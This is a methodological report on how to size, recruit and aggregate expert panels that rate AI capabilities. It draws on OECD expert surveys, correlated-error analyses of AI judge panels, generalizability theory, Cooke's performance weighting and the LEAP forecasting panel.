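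Correlations between experts' answers are often high. Broomell and Budescu cite studies that found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. The formula for effective panel size uses the correlation between experts' errors instead, because experts who are all correct also give the same answers.

Older data on business forecasts show how quickly the benefit of extra people can run out. Ashton and Ashton (1985), in *Aggregating Subjective Forecasts*, asked 13 managers and sales staff at the publisher of *Time* to forecast how many advertising pages the magazine would sell in a year. Each made 42 forecasts, covering 1965 to 1978. Ashton and Ashton then averaged the forecasts of every possible group of two people, of three, and so on. The last two columns below compare their results with the formulas' predictions.

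| People averaged | Measured error | Predicted with independent errors | Predicted with ρ = 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5% | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| 2 | 8.9% | 7.4% | 8.9% |
| 5 | 7.7% | 4.7% | 7.7% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 3.7% | 7.4% |
| 13 | 7.2% | 2.9% | 7.2% |

The close fit in the last column shows how much error these forecasters shared. Together, the 13 were about as accurate as two independent forecasters would have been, and a group of five gave 85% of the improvement that all 13 did. The fit doesn't prove the theory, because squared errors averaged over all possible groups have to follow a curve of this shape.

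The larger groups still offered some protection against a bad choice of people. The worst single forecaster was wrong by 20.2% on average and the worst group of five by 12.6%. The worst group of eight was wrong by 10.4%, slightly better than the average individual. Part of this drop in the worst error is unavoidable, because groups of eight drawn from the same 13 people share many members.

### Why the spread doesn't reveal shared error

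An organiser can't work out ρ from how far the experts on one panel disagree, because shared error moves all their answers together. If ten experts' answers have a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error of their average appears to be 4.7 points, but the true standard error could be much larger, depending on ρ.

| True correlation between errors | Typical shared error | Typical error of the panel's average |
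|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.7 |
| 0.3 | 9.8 | 10.9 |
| 0.6 | 18.4 | 19.0 |

In an experiment with AI forecasters, the tiny spread of the forecasts did not indicate how large their errors were. In *Prompting for Policy*, Iadisernia and Camassa (2025) had the language model GPT-4o play 2,368 economics experts and answer the European Central Bank's quarterly survey of forecasters. The typical standard deviation of its forecasts for the next year's inflation was 0.04 percentage points, compared with 0.24 for the human panel of just under 60 people. An organiser who applied the simple formula would get a standard error below 0.001 points for the AI panel and about 0.03 for the human panel. Yet the two panels were about equally accurate. The 2,368 personas were all one model answering repeatedly, and its forecasts were just as good without any persona.

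To measure ρ, an organiser needs items with known answers. An expert's error on an item is the difference between their rating and the known answer, and ρ is the average correlation of these errors across all pairs of experts. The organiser should also check the average error, because the correlation measures only whether errors rise and fall together. It can be zero even if every expert is 20 points too low on every item.

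### Panels of AI judges

Researchers can measure shared error much more easily in panels of AI models, because the models can answer thousands of questions with known answers. Developers often have several models vote on the quality of an AI's work, hoping that models from different companies will correct one another's mistakes.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven companies. In the main test, the models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. For each pair, Kohli treated the most common answer from 100 people as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Five of them were equivalent to 2.0, and at that correlation, adding more similar models could not raise the figure above 2.6.

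The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. If the models had made their errors independently, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine models agreed on 319 items, and 9.1% of these unanimous verdicts were wrong, compared with about 0.02% expected if errors were independent. Choosing models from different companies made little difference, as the correlation was 0.39 between models from different companies and 0.44 between models from the same company.

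Kohli estimates that ten people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones on the same kinds of task, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.08 to 0.16. The estimate doesn't show how much error AI experts share, because the people were ordinary annotators and their own majority defined the correct answer. Kohli also simulated each group of ten by drawing answers at random from the 100, which removes any bias that one person repeats from item to item.

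Effective panel size also doesn't measure accuracy. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had AI judges choose the better of two responses. Three leading models from different companies had an error correlation of 0.56, which made them equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. A mixed panel of 11 strong and weak models was equivalent to 3.8. Yet the majority vote of the three leading models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the mixed panel. An organiser shouldn't fill a panel with less competent people only because they make different mistakes.

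Shared error can also make a weak result look statistically significant. In one test, Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 100 pairs of responses, with each pair judged by ten models. Counting all 1,000 votes as independent gave a significant result in 79% of the samples, while counting each pair once did so in 52%. In two other categories of question, the counting method made little difference.

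Treating every rating from a human panel as an independent opinion is a similar mistake. The 11 numeracy experts gave 616 ratings in total, which would give a standard error of at most 2 points if the ratings were independent. The actual standard error was 10.6 points.

### More experts or more items

An expert's time is limited, so an organiser may have to choose between a few people who rate many items and many people who rate a few. The best choice depends on why the ratings vary. *Generalizability theory*, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, splits the variance of ratings into components. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter, applies it to tests of AI systems. The same method works for a panel that rates AI on a set of items, where there are three components:

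- **Leniency**: some experts give higher ratings than others on everything.
- **Difficulty**: the whole panel rates some items higher than others.
- **Remainder**: an expert rates a particular item higher or lower than their leniency and the item's difficulty would predict. This includes the *interaction* between expert and item, such as a vision researcher's special confidence about charts, as well as random inconsistency.

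The following invented ratings show how to calculate them.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 100 | 70 | 60 | 50 | 70 |
| Expert B | 60 | 60 | 50 | 30 | 50 |
| Expert C | 50 | 50 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Average | 70 | 60 | 40 | 30 | 50 |

1. For each rating, subtract the expert's average and the item's average, then add the overall average. For Expert A on Item 1, this leaves 100 − 70 − 70 + 50 = 10. Six of the 12 ratings leave 10 or −10, and the others leave 0. The squares add up to 600. Dividing by (experts − 1) × (items − 1), which is 6, gives a remainder of 100.
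2. The experts' averages are 20, 0 and −20 points from the overall average. The squares add up to 800. Multiplying by the four items and dividing by (experts − 1) gives 1,600. Subtracting the remainder and dividing by the number of items gives a leniency of (1,600 − 100) / 4 = 375.
3. The same steps for the items' averages give 1,000, and a difficulty of (1,000 − 100) / 3 = 300.

The organiser can then predict the precision of the overall average for a panel of any size:

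variance of the average = leniency / experts + difficulty / items + remainder / (experts × items)

With three experts and four items, the variance is 125 + 75 + 8, and its square root, the standard error, is 14.4 points. Doubling the number of experts would reduce the standard error to 11.9, while doubling the number of items would reduce it to 12.9. Adding experts helps more here because leniency is the largest part of the sum. If the organiser cares only about these four items and doesn't regard them as a sample of a wider skill, the difficulty term drops out and the case for more experts is even stronger.

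The number of experts needed changes if the organiser wants to know which items are hardest for AI. Leniency doesn't affect that ranking, because a lenient expert raises every item's score equally. The reliability of the ranking is difficulty / (difficulty + remainder / experts), which is 0.75 for one of these experts and 0.90 for all three. The three rank the items well even though their averages are 40 points apart.

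In the OECD's numeracy panel, almost all the variation between the experts' averages must have come from differences in leniency. The averages had a variance of 35.1², or about 1,230. Even if the remainder had been as large as a scale from 0 to 100 allows, averaging over 56 items would have reduced its contribution to about 45. Doubling the number of items would therefore have lowered the standard error from 10.6 to 10.5 at best.

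It would have been better to ask three times as many experts to rate a third of the items each. The total number of ratings would have been about the same, but the standard error would have fallen to roughly 6 points, provided that every expert received a similar mix of items. Baret and colleagues considered giving each expert only some of the questions, but warn that this needs a large panel to make up for the missing answers.

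The experts on the July 2022 occupational panel, by contrast, had similar averages but disagreed about particular tasks, which suggests that they differed little in leniency and that the remainder was large. More experts would have made the verdict on each task more reliable, and more tasks would have given a better estimate for occupational work in general.

If each expert rates each item only once, this method can't separate a real interaction from random inconsistency, so some experts need to rate a few items again without seeing their first answers. The method also can't detect errors that the experts share.

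### The chance of missing a specialist

A panel can be large enough for a precise average and still include nobody who knows about a particular kind of item. Suppose that 10% of a field are specialists in reading charts. Each randomly chosen expert has a 90% chance of not being one, so the chance that a panel of 11 has none is 0.9¹¹, or 31%. The organiser needs 29 people for a 95% chance of including at least one specialist, and 46 for a 95% chance of including at least two.

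Most tests need several kinds of specialist. If a test needs five kinds, each making up a different 10% of the field, a random panel of 11 includes at least one of each only 11% of the time. A panel of 44 would raise this to 95%.

Reserving seats for specialists guarantees full coverage with a much smaller panel. An organiser who sets aside five of the 11 seats, one for each kind of specialist, still has six for other experts. Two seats for each kind would be safer, because specialists can differ widely on their own subject, as the four mathematics specialists did in September 2022.

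The disadvantage is that the panel no longer represents the field. Two chart specialists on a panel of 11 make up 18% of the panel, but chart specialists are only 10% of the field, so a simple average gives their opinions extra weight. This is usually acceptable when the question is what AI can do, because the organiser wants the right answer, not a poll of the profession.

A reserved seat also doesn't guarantee any influence, so the specialists still need to share their evidence before the panel rates.

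### The OECD's test with 12 and 33 experts

In June 2022 the OECD tested whether a larger panel gives different results. It asked 12 core experts, who already knew the project, and 33 new experts to rate AI on the same school science questions.

| Difficulty of the questions | 12 core experts | 33 new experts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 78% | 73% | 5 points |
| Medium | 62% | 53% | 9 points |
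| Hard | 56% | 45% | 11 points |

The OECD considered these results similar and concluded that more experts "do not add value to the results". It decided to rely on small groups of familiar experts in future, partly because the large survey had been expensive.

The results don't support that conclusion. The gap widens with difficulty, and on the hard questions the core experts were above 50% while the new ones were below it. Chance could explain the gaps, but the study was too small to rule out important differences. If the standard deviation in both groups was about 16 points, which is typical of the OECD's science and literacy panels, the difference between their averages has a standard error of 5.4 points. The average gap of about 8 points is then compatible with a range from a 2-point gap in the opposite direction to a 19-point gap in the same direction.

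The groups also differed in more than size:

- **Experience**: 15 of the 33 new experts were graduate students. If the other 18 agreed with the core experts about the hard questions, the students must have averaged about 32% to produce the gap.
- **Scale**: the new experts could choose any number from 0% to 100%. The earlier panels had chosen from five fixed steps.
- **Preparation**: the core experts received the questions in advance, while the new ones first saw them in the survey.
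- **Discussion**: the core experts met online after rating, and the new ones had no contact with one another. Core experts had also discussed AI's abilities in earlier rounds, which may have given them better information or the same blind spots.

Any of these differences could have caused a gap, or hidden one by working in the opposite direction.

Even a perfectly matched comparison would have been a poor test of whether panel size matters. Panels of 12 and 33 experts from the same field should in theory give the same average, apart from chance variation. The larger panel's result would change less if somebody repeated the study with other experts. At a standard deviation of 16 points, the standard error falls from 4.6 points with 12 experts to 2.8 with 33. On a subject as divisive as numeracy, it would fall from 10.1 to 6.1.

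The OECD's decision may still have been sensible. If experts' errors have a correlation of 0.3, 12 experts are worth 2.8 independent ones and 33 are worth 3.1, which hardly justifies the cost of the extra 21. But the OECD would need to know how much error its experts share, which it can't learn by comparing two averages.

### How hard it is to recruit experts

The OECD contacted 189 people for its large panel, of whom 63 expressed interest and 33 finished the survey.

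| | Contacted | Interested | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts whom core experts had recommended | 119 | 34 | 13 |
| Experts whom the OECD had found itself | 51 | 10 | 5 |
| Graduate students | 19 | 19 | 15 |
| Total | 189 | 63 | 33 |

The overall completion rate of 17% is too high to use as a guide to recruiting experienced experts. Only 18 of the 170 experienced experts finished, or 11%. The overall rate also includes 19 students who had already responded to a form that the OECD sent to university forums and its core experts, and nobody knows how many students saw that form.

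In Baret and colleagues' study, 29% of experts contacted with a recommendation replied, compared with 20% of those without one, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The paper stresses the value of recommendations because 77% of the experienced experts who replied had been recommended through the core group, but so had 70% of those contacted. Recommendations may increase shared error, since experts tend to suggest people they have worked with or whose views they know. An organiser who relies on them should ask people from different institutions and subfields for names.

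The OECD also ran an experiment on payment. It randomly divided the 44 experienced experts who had shown interest into four groups of 11. It offered one group €800 each, the second credit as co-authors of a future report, the third both, and the fourth neither. Offering both worked best. More than half of those offered only the money finished the survey, compared with fewer than one in five of those offered only co-authorship.

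These results imply that at least 13 of the 22 experts offered money finished, and at most five of the other 22 did. The groups were small, but a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. When the OECD asked participants why they had taken part, the most common reason was interest in the study, so relying on their answers alone would have underestimated the effect of payment.

At these rates, about 15% of the experienced experts an organiser contacts would finish a paid survey. A panel of 49 would require roughly 320 invitations and cost €39,200 in fees, excluding staff time.

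### Setting a minimum size

An organiser can set a minimum before sending any invitations.

1. **Choose the result and the margin.** The organiser decides whether the decision depends on an overall average, a ranking of items or verdicts on single items, and how large an error would change the decision. For an average with a 95% margin of 15 points either way, the standard error must be 7.5.
2. **Estimate the spread.** The standard deviation can come from a similar panel or from a pilot with eight or ten people. Without either, 35 is a cautious choice for a disputed subject, and 50 is the worst case.
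3. **Calculate the number for precision.** This is (SD / standard error)². At a standard deviation of 35, a standard error of 7.5 takes 22 experts. At 15 it takes only four, but a panel that small gives a poor estimate of its own spread.
4. **Calculate the number for coverage.** The organiser lists the kinds of specialist the items require and reserves two seats for each. Five kinds take ten seats. The minimum is the larger of the numbers from this step and the previous one, in this case 22 experts, of whom ten are specialists.
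5. **Check what more experts would add.** If the panel can rate some items with known answers, the organiser can estimate ρ. Kohli's estimates for AI judges settled down at about 200 items. With 20 items, the correlation between two experts is uncertain by about 0.4 in either direction. If there are no such items, the organiser can try values of 0.1 and 0.3. At 0.3, doubling the panel from 22 to 44 would raise its effective size only from 3.0 to 3.2, so the money would be better spent on testing a current AI system on some of the items or finding experts who use different evidence.
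6. **Invite enough people.** At the OECD's rates for paid experts, 22 completed surveys take about 145 invitations. The organiser should track the reserved seats separately, because the specialists may be the ones who decline.
7. **Plan for a second round of recruitment.** Once the ratings are in, the organiser calculates the actual standard error. If it is above 7.5, more experts from the same list can join. The organiser should write down this rule in advance and apply it to the standard error alone, so that nobody can keep recruiting until the average comes out as they hoped.

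## Combining the answers into one result

Two organisers can publish opposite conclusions from the same expert ratings, because there are several reasonable ways to combine a panel's answers into a single figure.

### Five rules applied to one item

| Rule | How it works |
|---|---|
| Simple majority | An item gets the verdict of more than half of the experts who said Yes or No |
| Two-thirds majority | The same, but at least two-thirds must agree, or the item gets no verdict |
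| Mean | Add up the ratings and divide by the number of experts |
| Median | Rank the ratings and take the middle one |
| Confidence-weighted vote | A hesitant Yes or No counts for less than a confident one |

Suppose 11 experts are split over an item much as the OECD's experts were over numeracy. Five rate it 10%, two rate it 50% and four rate it 90%. The last column shows the results if one of the experts who chose 10% switches to 90%.

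| Rule | Original result | After one expert changes camp |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority, omitting 50% | No, by 5 to 4 | Yes, by 5 to 4 |
| Two-thirds majority, omitting 50% | No verdict | No verdict |
| Mean | 46% | 54% |
| Median | 50% | 50% |
| Confidence-weighted, omitting 50% | No verdict | No verdict |

In the confidence-weighted vote, each rating of 10% counts as 0.9 of a No vote. The five No votes therefore total 4.5, which is exactly half of the nine votes and so not a majority.

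The median looks stable here only because two undecided experts happen to be in the middle. If a second expert moved from 10% to 90%, the median would jump from 50% to 90%, while the mean would rise from 54% to 61%.

The majority rule can magnify one person's influence over a whole test. If these 11 experts gave the same ratings to all 56 numeracy items, one expert switching camps would change the published share of the test that AI can solve from 0% to 100%. The OECD's camps weren't quite that uniform, but most of their members repeated the same verdict from item to item.

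Majority voting also removes doubts that all the experts share. If every expert gives AI a 70% chance of solving each of 50 items, the majority verdict is that AI can solve all 50. Averaging the experts' probabilities gives an estimate of 35, which is about how many AI will solve if those probabilities are accurate.

The mean also has a weakness, since 46% is close to the opinion of only two of the 11 experts. The OECD preferred the majority rule for the adult tests because the results are easier to interpret, although the rule ignores minority opinions. It used the mean for the school science questions. Its two-thirds for numeracy is therefore a share of items, while its 78% for easy science questions is an average level of confidence, so the two aren't comparable.

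### A stricter rule can give a higher score

The literacy test has 12 items at the highest level of difficulty. The OECD leaves out those on which too few experts agree to give a verdict. According to the OECD, AI could solve 70% of the remaining items by simple majority and 86% by two-thirds majority. The share is higher under the stricter rule because that rule leaves out more items.

| Rule | Yes | No | No verdict | Published result | Share of all 12 items |
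|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 7 | 3 | 2 | 70% | 58% |
| Two-thirds majority | 6 | 1 | 5 | 86% | 50% |

The stricter rule removed one Yes and two Nos, which raised the percentage of Yes verdicts among the remaining items. If the organiser instead counts Yes verdicts as a share of all 12 items, the stricter rule gives the lower result.

A range would be more informative than either percentage. Under the simple majority rule, AI could solve 7 to 9 of the 12 items (58% to 75%), depending on the two undecided ones. Under the two-thirds rule, the range is 50% to 92%.

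The six hardest numeracy items show the same problem. The OECD's result was 40% by simple majority (two Yes verdicts out of five) and 25% when it weighted votes by confidence (one out of four).

The two majority rules gave similar results on the easier literacy items, where the experts mostly agreed. Applying a second rule is therefore a quick way to find out which results depend on the rule.

### How AI's numeracy appeared to decline

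The OECD's majority results for literacy rose from 55% in 2016 to 80% in 2021. For numeracy, they fell by 14 percentage points between the pilot and the follow-up of 2021 and 2022. The OECD reports a fall of 35 points at the highest level of difficulty and 19 points at Level 3, though another of its accounts gives 16 for Level 3.

AI had not become worse at arithmetic. The experts' discussion suggested that its numeracy had probably changed little between 2016 and 2021. Several language models adapted for mathematics came out before the last four experts gave their ratings in September 2022.

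Most of the apparent decline on the harder items came from narrow majorities. In both studies, these items received similar numbers of Yes and No votes, so a single vote usually decided the verdict. At the highest level, the result fell from 75% to 40%. With only six items, 75% must mean three Yes verdicts out of four, and 40% two out of five, so the fall came from one fewer Yes and two more Nos. When the OECD averaged the ratings instead, numeracy still declined, but by less at Level 3 and above.

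The panel had also changed. Five of the 11 experts from 2016 didn't return, and all five had given numeracy ratings that averaged more than 51%. Three of the five people who replaced them were among the four lowest raters in the follow-up. The four mathematics specialists were new as well. Some experts also now had a more general AI system in mind.

The OECD tried to remove the effect of membership by looking only at the six experts who took part both times. By simple majority, their result rose from 54% to 93% at Level 3 and from 20% to 60% at the highest level. A rise is more plausible, but the majority rule probably exaggerated it too. The average of the six experts' mean ratings rose only from 58% to 67%, because one expert's mean fell from 70% to 2%, which offset much of the others' increase. The OECD found that the change in the six experts' ratings wasn't statistically significant.

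An organiser who repeats a panel should invite the same people, report the returning members' answers separately and publish the mean next to any majority result. If the mean and the majority result change in different directions between rounds, the panel hasn't measured a trend.

### Discussion or arithmetic

Experts can also try to reach a consensus by talking to one another. Baret and colleagues call this behavioural aggregation, as distinct from mathematical aggregation, in which the organiser calculates a result from separate answers. Many procedures combine the two.

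| Procedure | Contact between experts | How the organiser gets the result |
|---|---|---|
| One-off survey | None | Usually averages the answers |
| Delphi method | Experts see an anonymous summary of the group's answers and may revise their own, often several times | Averages the final answers |
| IDEA protocol | Experts answer, discuss their answers and then answer again in private | Combines the second answers, with equal or unequal weights |
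| Facilitated meeting | Experts discuss the question until they agree | Records the consensus |

The best argument for discussion is that only one member may have the crucial information. Suppose ten experts rate an item 25%, while the eleventh has watched a system do the task and says 100%. The mean is 32%, and the majority verdict is No by ten votes to one. A formula that weights all experts equally cannot give the eleventh more influence for having seen the system work. In a discussion, that expert can describe the system, and the others can ask how it was tested and change their minds.

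Baret and colleagues considered this especially important for AI, because nobody can follow every new system. Discussion also helps clear up misunderstandings about the question.

In a discussion, people may change their minds for bad reasons. A confident or senior member can dominate, and others may conform to avoid an argument. Groups can also become more extreme or more certain than their members were at the start. A skilled facilitator withholds their own opinion and makes sure that everybody speaks, but the result then depends partly on the facilitator, so another organiser would have difficulty reproducing it.

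The Delphi method reduces social pressure by keeping answers anonymous. However, Hanea, Burgman and colleagues point out in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* that experts' answers can converge over several rounds without becoming more accurate. An expert who sees only that the group's average is 40% doesn't learn why the others answered as they did. Feedback seems to help more when it includes the experts' reasons.

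Discussion could also make experts' errors more alike, which would reduce the effective size of the panel. Hanea and colleagues looked for this effect in data from a forecasting tournament run by a research agency of the US intelligence services. The 150 participants worked in groups of about ten on questions about political, economic and military events. Under the IDEA protocol, they saw and discussed each other's forecasts before making a second forecast in private. The correlation between participants' answers was effectively the same before and after discussion, but this may not hold for a group of AI researchers who already know one another.

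The OECD's modified Delphi method gave experts a survey, a meeting and then a second survey in which they could revise their ratings. The experts revised their ratings aloud in the meeting but never in the second survey. Baret and colleagues suggest this was because the experts felt they had already corrected themselves in the meeting and because rating so many items had taken a long time. The OECD then stopped offering the second survey.

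This left the OECD with numbers that showed disagreement and a record of discussions that showed a good deal of agreement. It used the discussions to supplement the numbers, which is reasonable, but a spoken consensus is hard to check. Members who say nothing may not agree, and the organiser decides how to summarise what the others said.

An organiser who collects final ratings during the meeting can have the group discuss only the ten most disputed items, then have each member rate those items again in private. If the organiser publishes both sets of ratings, readers can see how much the discussion changed them.

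### Giving better experts more weight

A mean gives every expert the same influence, while *performance weighting* gives more influence to experts who have done well on test questions. The best-known version of performance weighting is the *classical model*, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed at Delft University of Technology. *Is every expert equal?* (Harkema, 2022) explains how it works.

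1. The organiser collects test questions from the experts' own field. The answers must be numbers that the organiser knows, or will soon know, but the experts don't.
2. For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high estimate. They should think there is a 5% chance that the true answer is below the low estimate, a 50% chance that it is below the middle one and a 95% chance that it is below the high one.
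3. The organiser calculates a *calibration score*, which measures how well these probabilities match the results. The three estimates divide the scale into four ranges, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers.
4. The organiser calculates an *information score*, which is higher when an expert's ranges are narrower.
5. Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores.

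For the calibration score, let *m* be the number of questions, *p* the share of answers that should fall into a range and *s* the share that actually does:

discrepancy = 2 × m × the sum of s × ln(s / p) over the four ranges

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a discrepancy at least this large by chance. The organiser can look it up in a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

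For the information score, let *w* be the share of the whole scale that a range covers:

information = the sum of p × ln(p / w) over the four ranges, averaged over all the questions

In the following invented example, three experts answer ten questions about the percentage of tasks that various AI systems completed. To keep the arithmetic simple, each expert gives the same three estimates for every question, and the middle estimate is 50%.

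| Expert | Low and high estimates | True answers in the four ranges | Calibration | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% and 80% | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 76% |
| B | 30% and 70% | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 23% |
| C | 40% and 60% | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.15 | 1% |

Expert C gives the narrowest ranges, but six of the ten true answers lie outside them, so C has almost no influence on the result. Calibration usually matters more than information in this model, because the calibration score falls very quickly when an expert is overconfident.

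The organiser then combines the experts' whole probability distributions in proportion to their weights. Averaging the experts' low and high estimates separately would be a mistake. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives the example of one expert who is 90% sure that a number is between 0 and 1 and another who is 90% sure it is between 10 and 11. Averaging the ends of their ranges gives 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely, whereas combining their distributions keeps both of the original ranges as possibilities.

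### Does performance weighting work?

Experts need checking, because fewer than a third of those in 33 studies were statistically accurate, as Colson and Cooke (2018) report in *Expert elicitation*. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) report that weighting experts by their performance did better than weighting them equally in all but one of the same studies. However, that comparison used the same questions to set the weights and to test them, which favours performance weighting.

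Cooke and colleagues ran a fairer test on 49 studies, mostly from fields such as health and natural hazards. They used about 80% of each study's test questions to set the performance weights and the rest to compare them with equal weights. Performance weights had the better combined score in 42 of the 49. Their average calibration score was slightly worse (0.43 compared with 0.54 for equal weights), but their ranges were narrower.

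For single best estimates, using the experts' ranges reduced error more than weighting the experts by performance did. Cooke and colleagues compared a simple average of the experts' middle estimates with equally weighted and performance-weighted distributions. The simple average had a typical error 1.46 times as large as that of the equally weighted distributions and 1.65 times as large as that of the performance-weighted ones. Performance weights therefore reduced the error by only about 12% compared with equal weights, and this comparison didn't keep any questions back for testing.

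In one of their examples, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' middle estimates was 533, but the medians of both combined distributions were close to 200. Distributions help because a few very high estimates can raise an average a lot but have little effect on the median of a combined distribution.

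Performance weighting makes sense only if some experts are better than others, not just luckier. To test this, Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers to each question among the members of a panel, 1,000 times for each study. If the differences between experts were only luck, the real panels should have looked like the shuffled ones. They didn't, although the researchers estimate that luck alone could explain the differences in about a fifth of the studies.

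Harkema ran a similar test on 50 studies and also rejected luck as the whole explanation. He could not reject it for health studies or policy studies alone, perhaps because there were fewer of them.

Cooke contributed to all of this evidence, as an author or as Harkema's supervisor. Hanea and colleagues describe a continuing dispute in which some researchers think stable differences between experts are too hard to measure. Hanea and colleagues also say that equal weights often do well compared with more sophisticated methods.

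The weights can also be unstable. In a study that asked 20 experts about ice sheets and used 16 test questions to weight them, Cooke and colleagues calculated the weights from every possible set of 13 questions. Only eight experts received weight in any of these sets, and seven of them had weights that ranged from zero to 100%. Leaving out a different three questions could therefore change whose answers alone determined the result.

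The organiser also has to find good test questions and somebody who understands the statistics, and Baret and colleagues warn that experts may resent being scored.

### Test questions about AI

Recent studies of AI provide plenty of questions with numerical answers.

| Possible test question | Answer |
|---|---|
| In what percentage of its GDPval comparisons did GPT-5 beat or tie with the human professional? | 39% |
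| How often did GDPval's automated grader agree with a human expert? | 65.7% |
| In Kohli's main test, how often was the majority vote of nine AI models right? | 72.0% |
| In Hossain and colleagues' test, how often did a majority of three leading AI judges pick the better response? | 93.3% |

These would be suitable for practice, but experts may remember published results or look them up. For the real test, the organiser can run a current system on some new tasks and keep the results private until the experts have answered. The tasks should resemble those the panel will be asked about, because somebody who predicts the results of language tests well may know little about robots.

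If the organiser can run AI on the items that the panel is judging, they can use the test results and don't need to weight the experts. Performance weights are more useful for tasks that nobody can test yet, such as those that depend on next year's systems or on robots that are hard to obtain. The organiser then has to assume that people who are good at predicting known results are also good at judging these tasks, which is plausible but difficult to check.

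For most AI panels, equal weights are the better choice for the main result. They are easy to explain, and nobody can change the result by choosing different test questions. An organiser with ten or more good test questions can also calculate a performance-weighted result, and should tell readers if it is very different from the equal-weighted one.

### What to publish

The organiser should choose the main rule before seeing any ratings, because it is tempting to prefer whichever rule gives the expected answer. The published result for the 11 experts in the first example could look like this:

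Eleven experts rated how likely it was that current AI could do this task. Five answered 10%, two answered 50% and four answered 90%. Those who answered 10% doubted that any system could read the table reliably, while those who answered 90% cited a published test in which a system had done so. Our main rule, set before the survey, was a simple majority that leaves out answers of 50%. It gives No by five votes to four, and one expert changing sides would reverse that. Our second rule, the mean, gives 46%.

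This takes only a few lines, and readers can see how the ratings were distributed, what each camp believed and how much the verdict depends on the rule. When the camps are this far apart, a separate figure for each is more useful to a ministry than a single figure in between.

For a whole test, the organiser can publish a table showing how many experts gave each answer to each item. The summary should state how many items received a Yes verdict, a No verdict or no verdict, and give the share of Yes verdicts both with and without the undecided items. If the experts rated some items again after a discussion, the table should include both sets of ratings.

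## How the mix of experts changes a forecast

A simple average gives the most influence to the group with the most members on the panel. If professions disagree about the future of AI, the forecast depends partly on how many people from each profession accepted the invitation.

### LEAP and its members

The best evidence on how the mix of experts changes a forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in June 2025. The panel had 339 experts at the time of its first results that November (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). They answer five or six questions a month, which takes a median of 44 minutes. They earn $2,000 for a full year and can win prizes for accurate forecasts.

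LEAP's organisers looked for the kind of people whom policymakers would consult.

| Group | Main ways LEAP found its members |
|---|---|
| Computer scientists | Most-cited authors on AI, and lead authors of the best-reviewed papers at two major conferences |
| Industry staff | Contributors to leading AI models, and technical staff at AI companies that had raised at least $500 million |
| Economists | Much-cited authors on AI and technology, members of a standing panel of US economists, and people at conferences on the economics of AI |
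| Policy researchers | Randomly chosen research staff from 62 think tanks and think-tank programmes |

LEAP also asked each person it invited to recommend two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with. This is a sensible precaution against recruiting only like-minded people.

LEAP gives the same surveys to about 60 superforecasters and over 1,000 members of the public, and reports their forecasts separately from the experts'. The superforecasters are generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts, mostly in geopolitics.

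LEAP calls each monthly survey a wave. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts answered in August and September 2025: 63 computer scientists, 57 industry staff, 60 economists and 97 policy researchers. Policy researchers made up 35% of the experts, but LEAP weights the answers so that each of the four groups counts for 25%.

### When the mix matters

Suppose the policy researchers in Wave 2 had given an event a 40% chance on average, and every other group had given it 20%. The organiser could combine these answers in two ways.

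- **Every person counts equally**: (97 × 40 + 180 × 20) / 277 = 27%
- **Every group counts equally**: (40 + 20 + 20 + 20) / 4 = 25%

The policy researchers gave a figure twice as high as everyone else's and were by far the largest group, yet the choice of weights changes the result by only 2 points. A short derivation shows why.

1. The panel's average is the sum of each group's share of the weight times that group's average.
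2. If the organiser changes the weights, the average therefore changes by the sum of each group's *change in share* times its average.
3. The shares always add up to 100%, so the changes in share add up to zero. Subtracting the same number from every group's average then makes no difference to the sum in step 2.
4. If all the groups have the same average, the organiser can subtract that average, which leaves only zeros. No change of weights can then alter the result.

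When one group differs from all the others, the sum simplifies to:

change in the result = change in that group's share × gap between that group and the others

In the example, the policy researchers' share falls by 10 percentage points and the gap is 20 points, so the result falls by 2 points. When several groups have different averages, the change is at most the share of weight that moves between groups times the gap between the highest and lowest averages.

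The mix of a panel therefore affects its result only as much as the groups differ. The effect is largest when an organiser recruits from a single profession, because the result then shifts by the full difference between the groups. A panel of only policy researchers would have said 40%.

Medians are less predictable. If everyone in one group says 20% and everyone in the other says 40%, the median jumps from 20% to 40% as the second group grows from just under half the panel to just over half. But a pooled median always lies between the lowest and highest group medians, so changing the mix also has no effect if the groups' medians are equal.

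### Professions differ little and individuals a lot

Murphy and colleagues compared the four professions in pairs on 68 forecasts from the first three waves. Only 32 of the 408 comparisons (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference.

Chance alone would produce about 20 significant results at the 5% threshold, and Murphy and colleagues consider the observed 32 similar to that. It is hard to tell whether the extra 12 reflect real differences, because many comparisons overlap. For example, the same people forecast the same outcome for several years.

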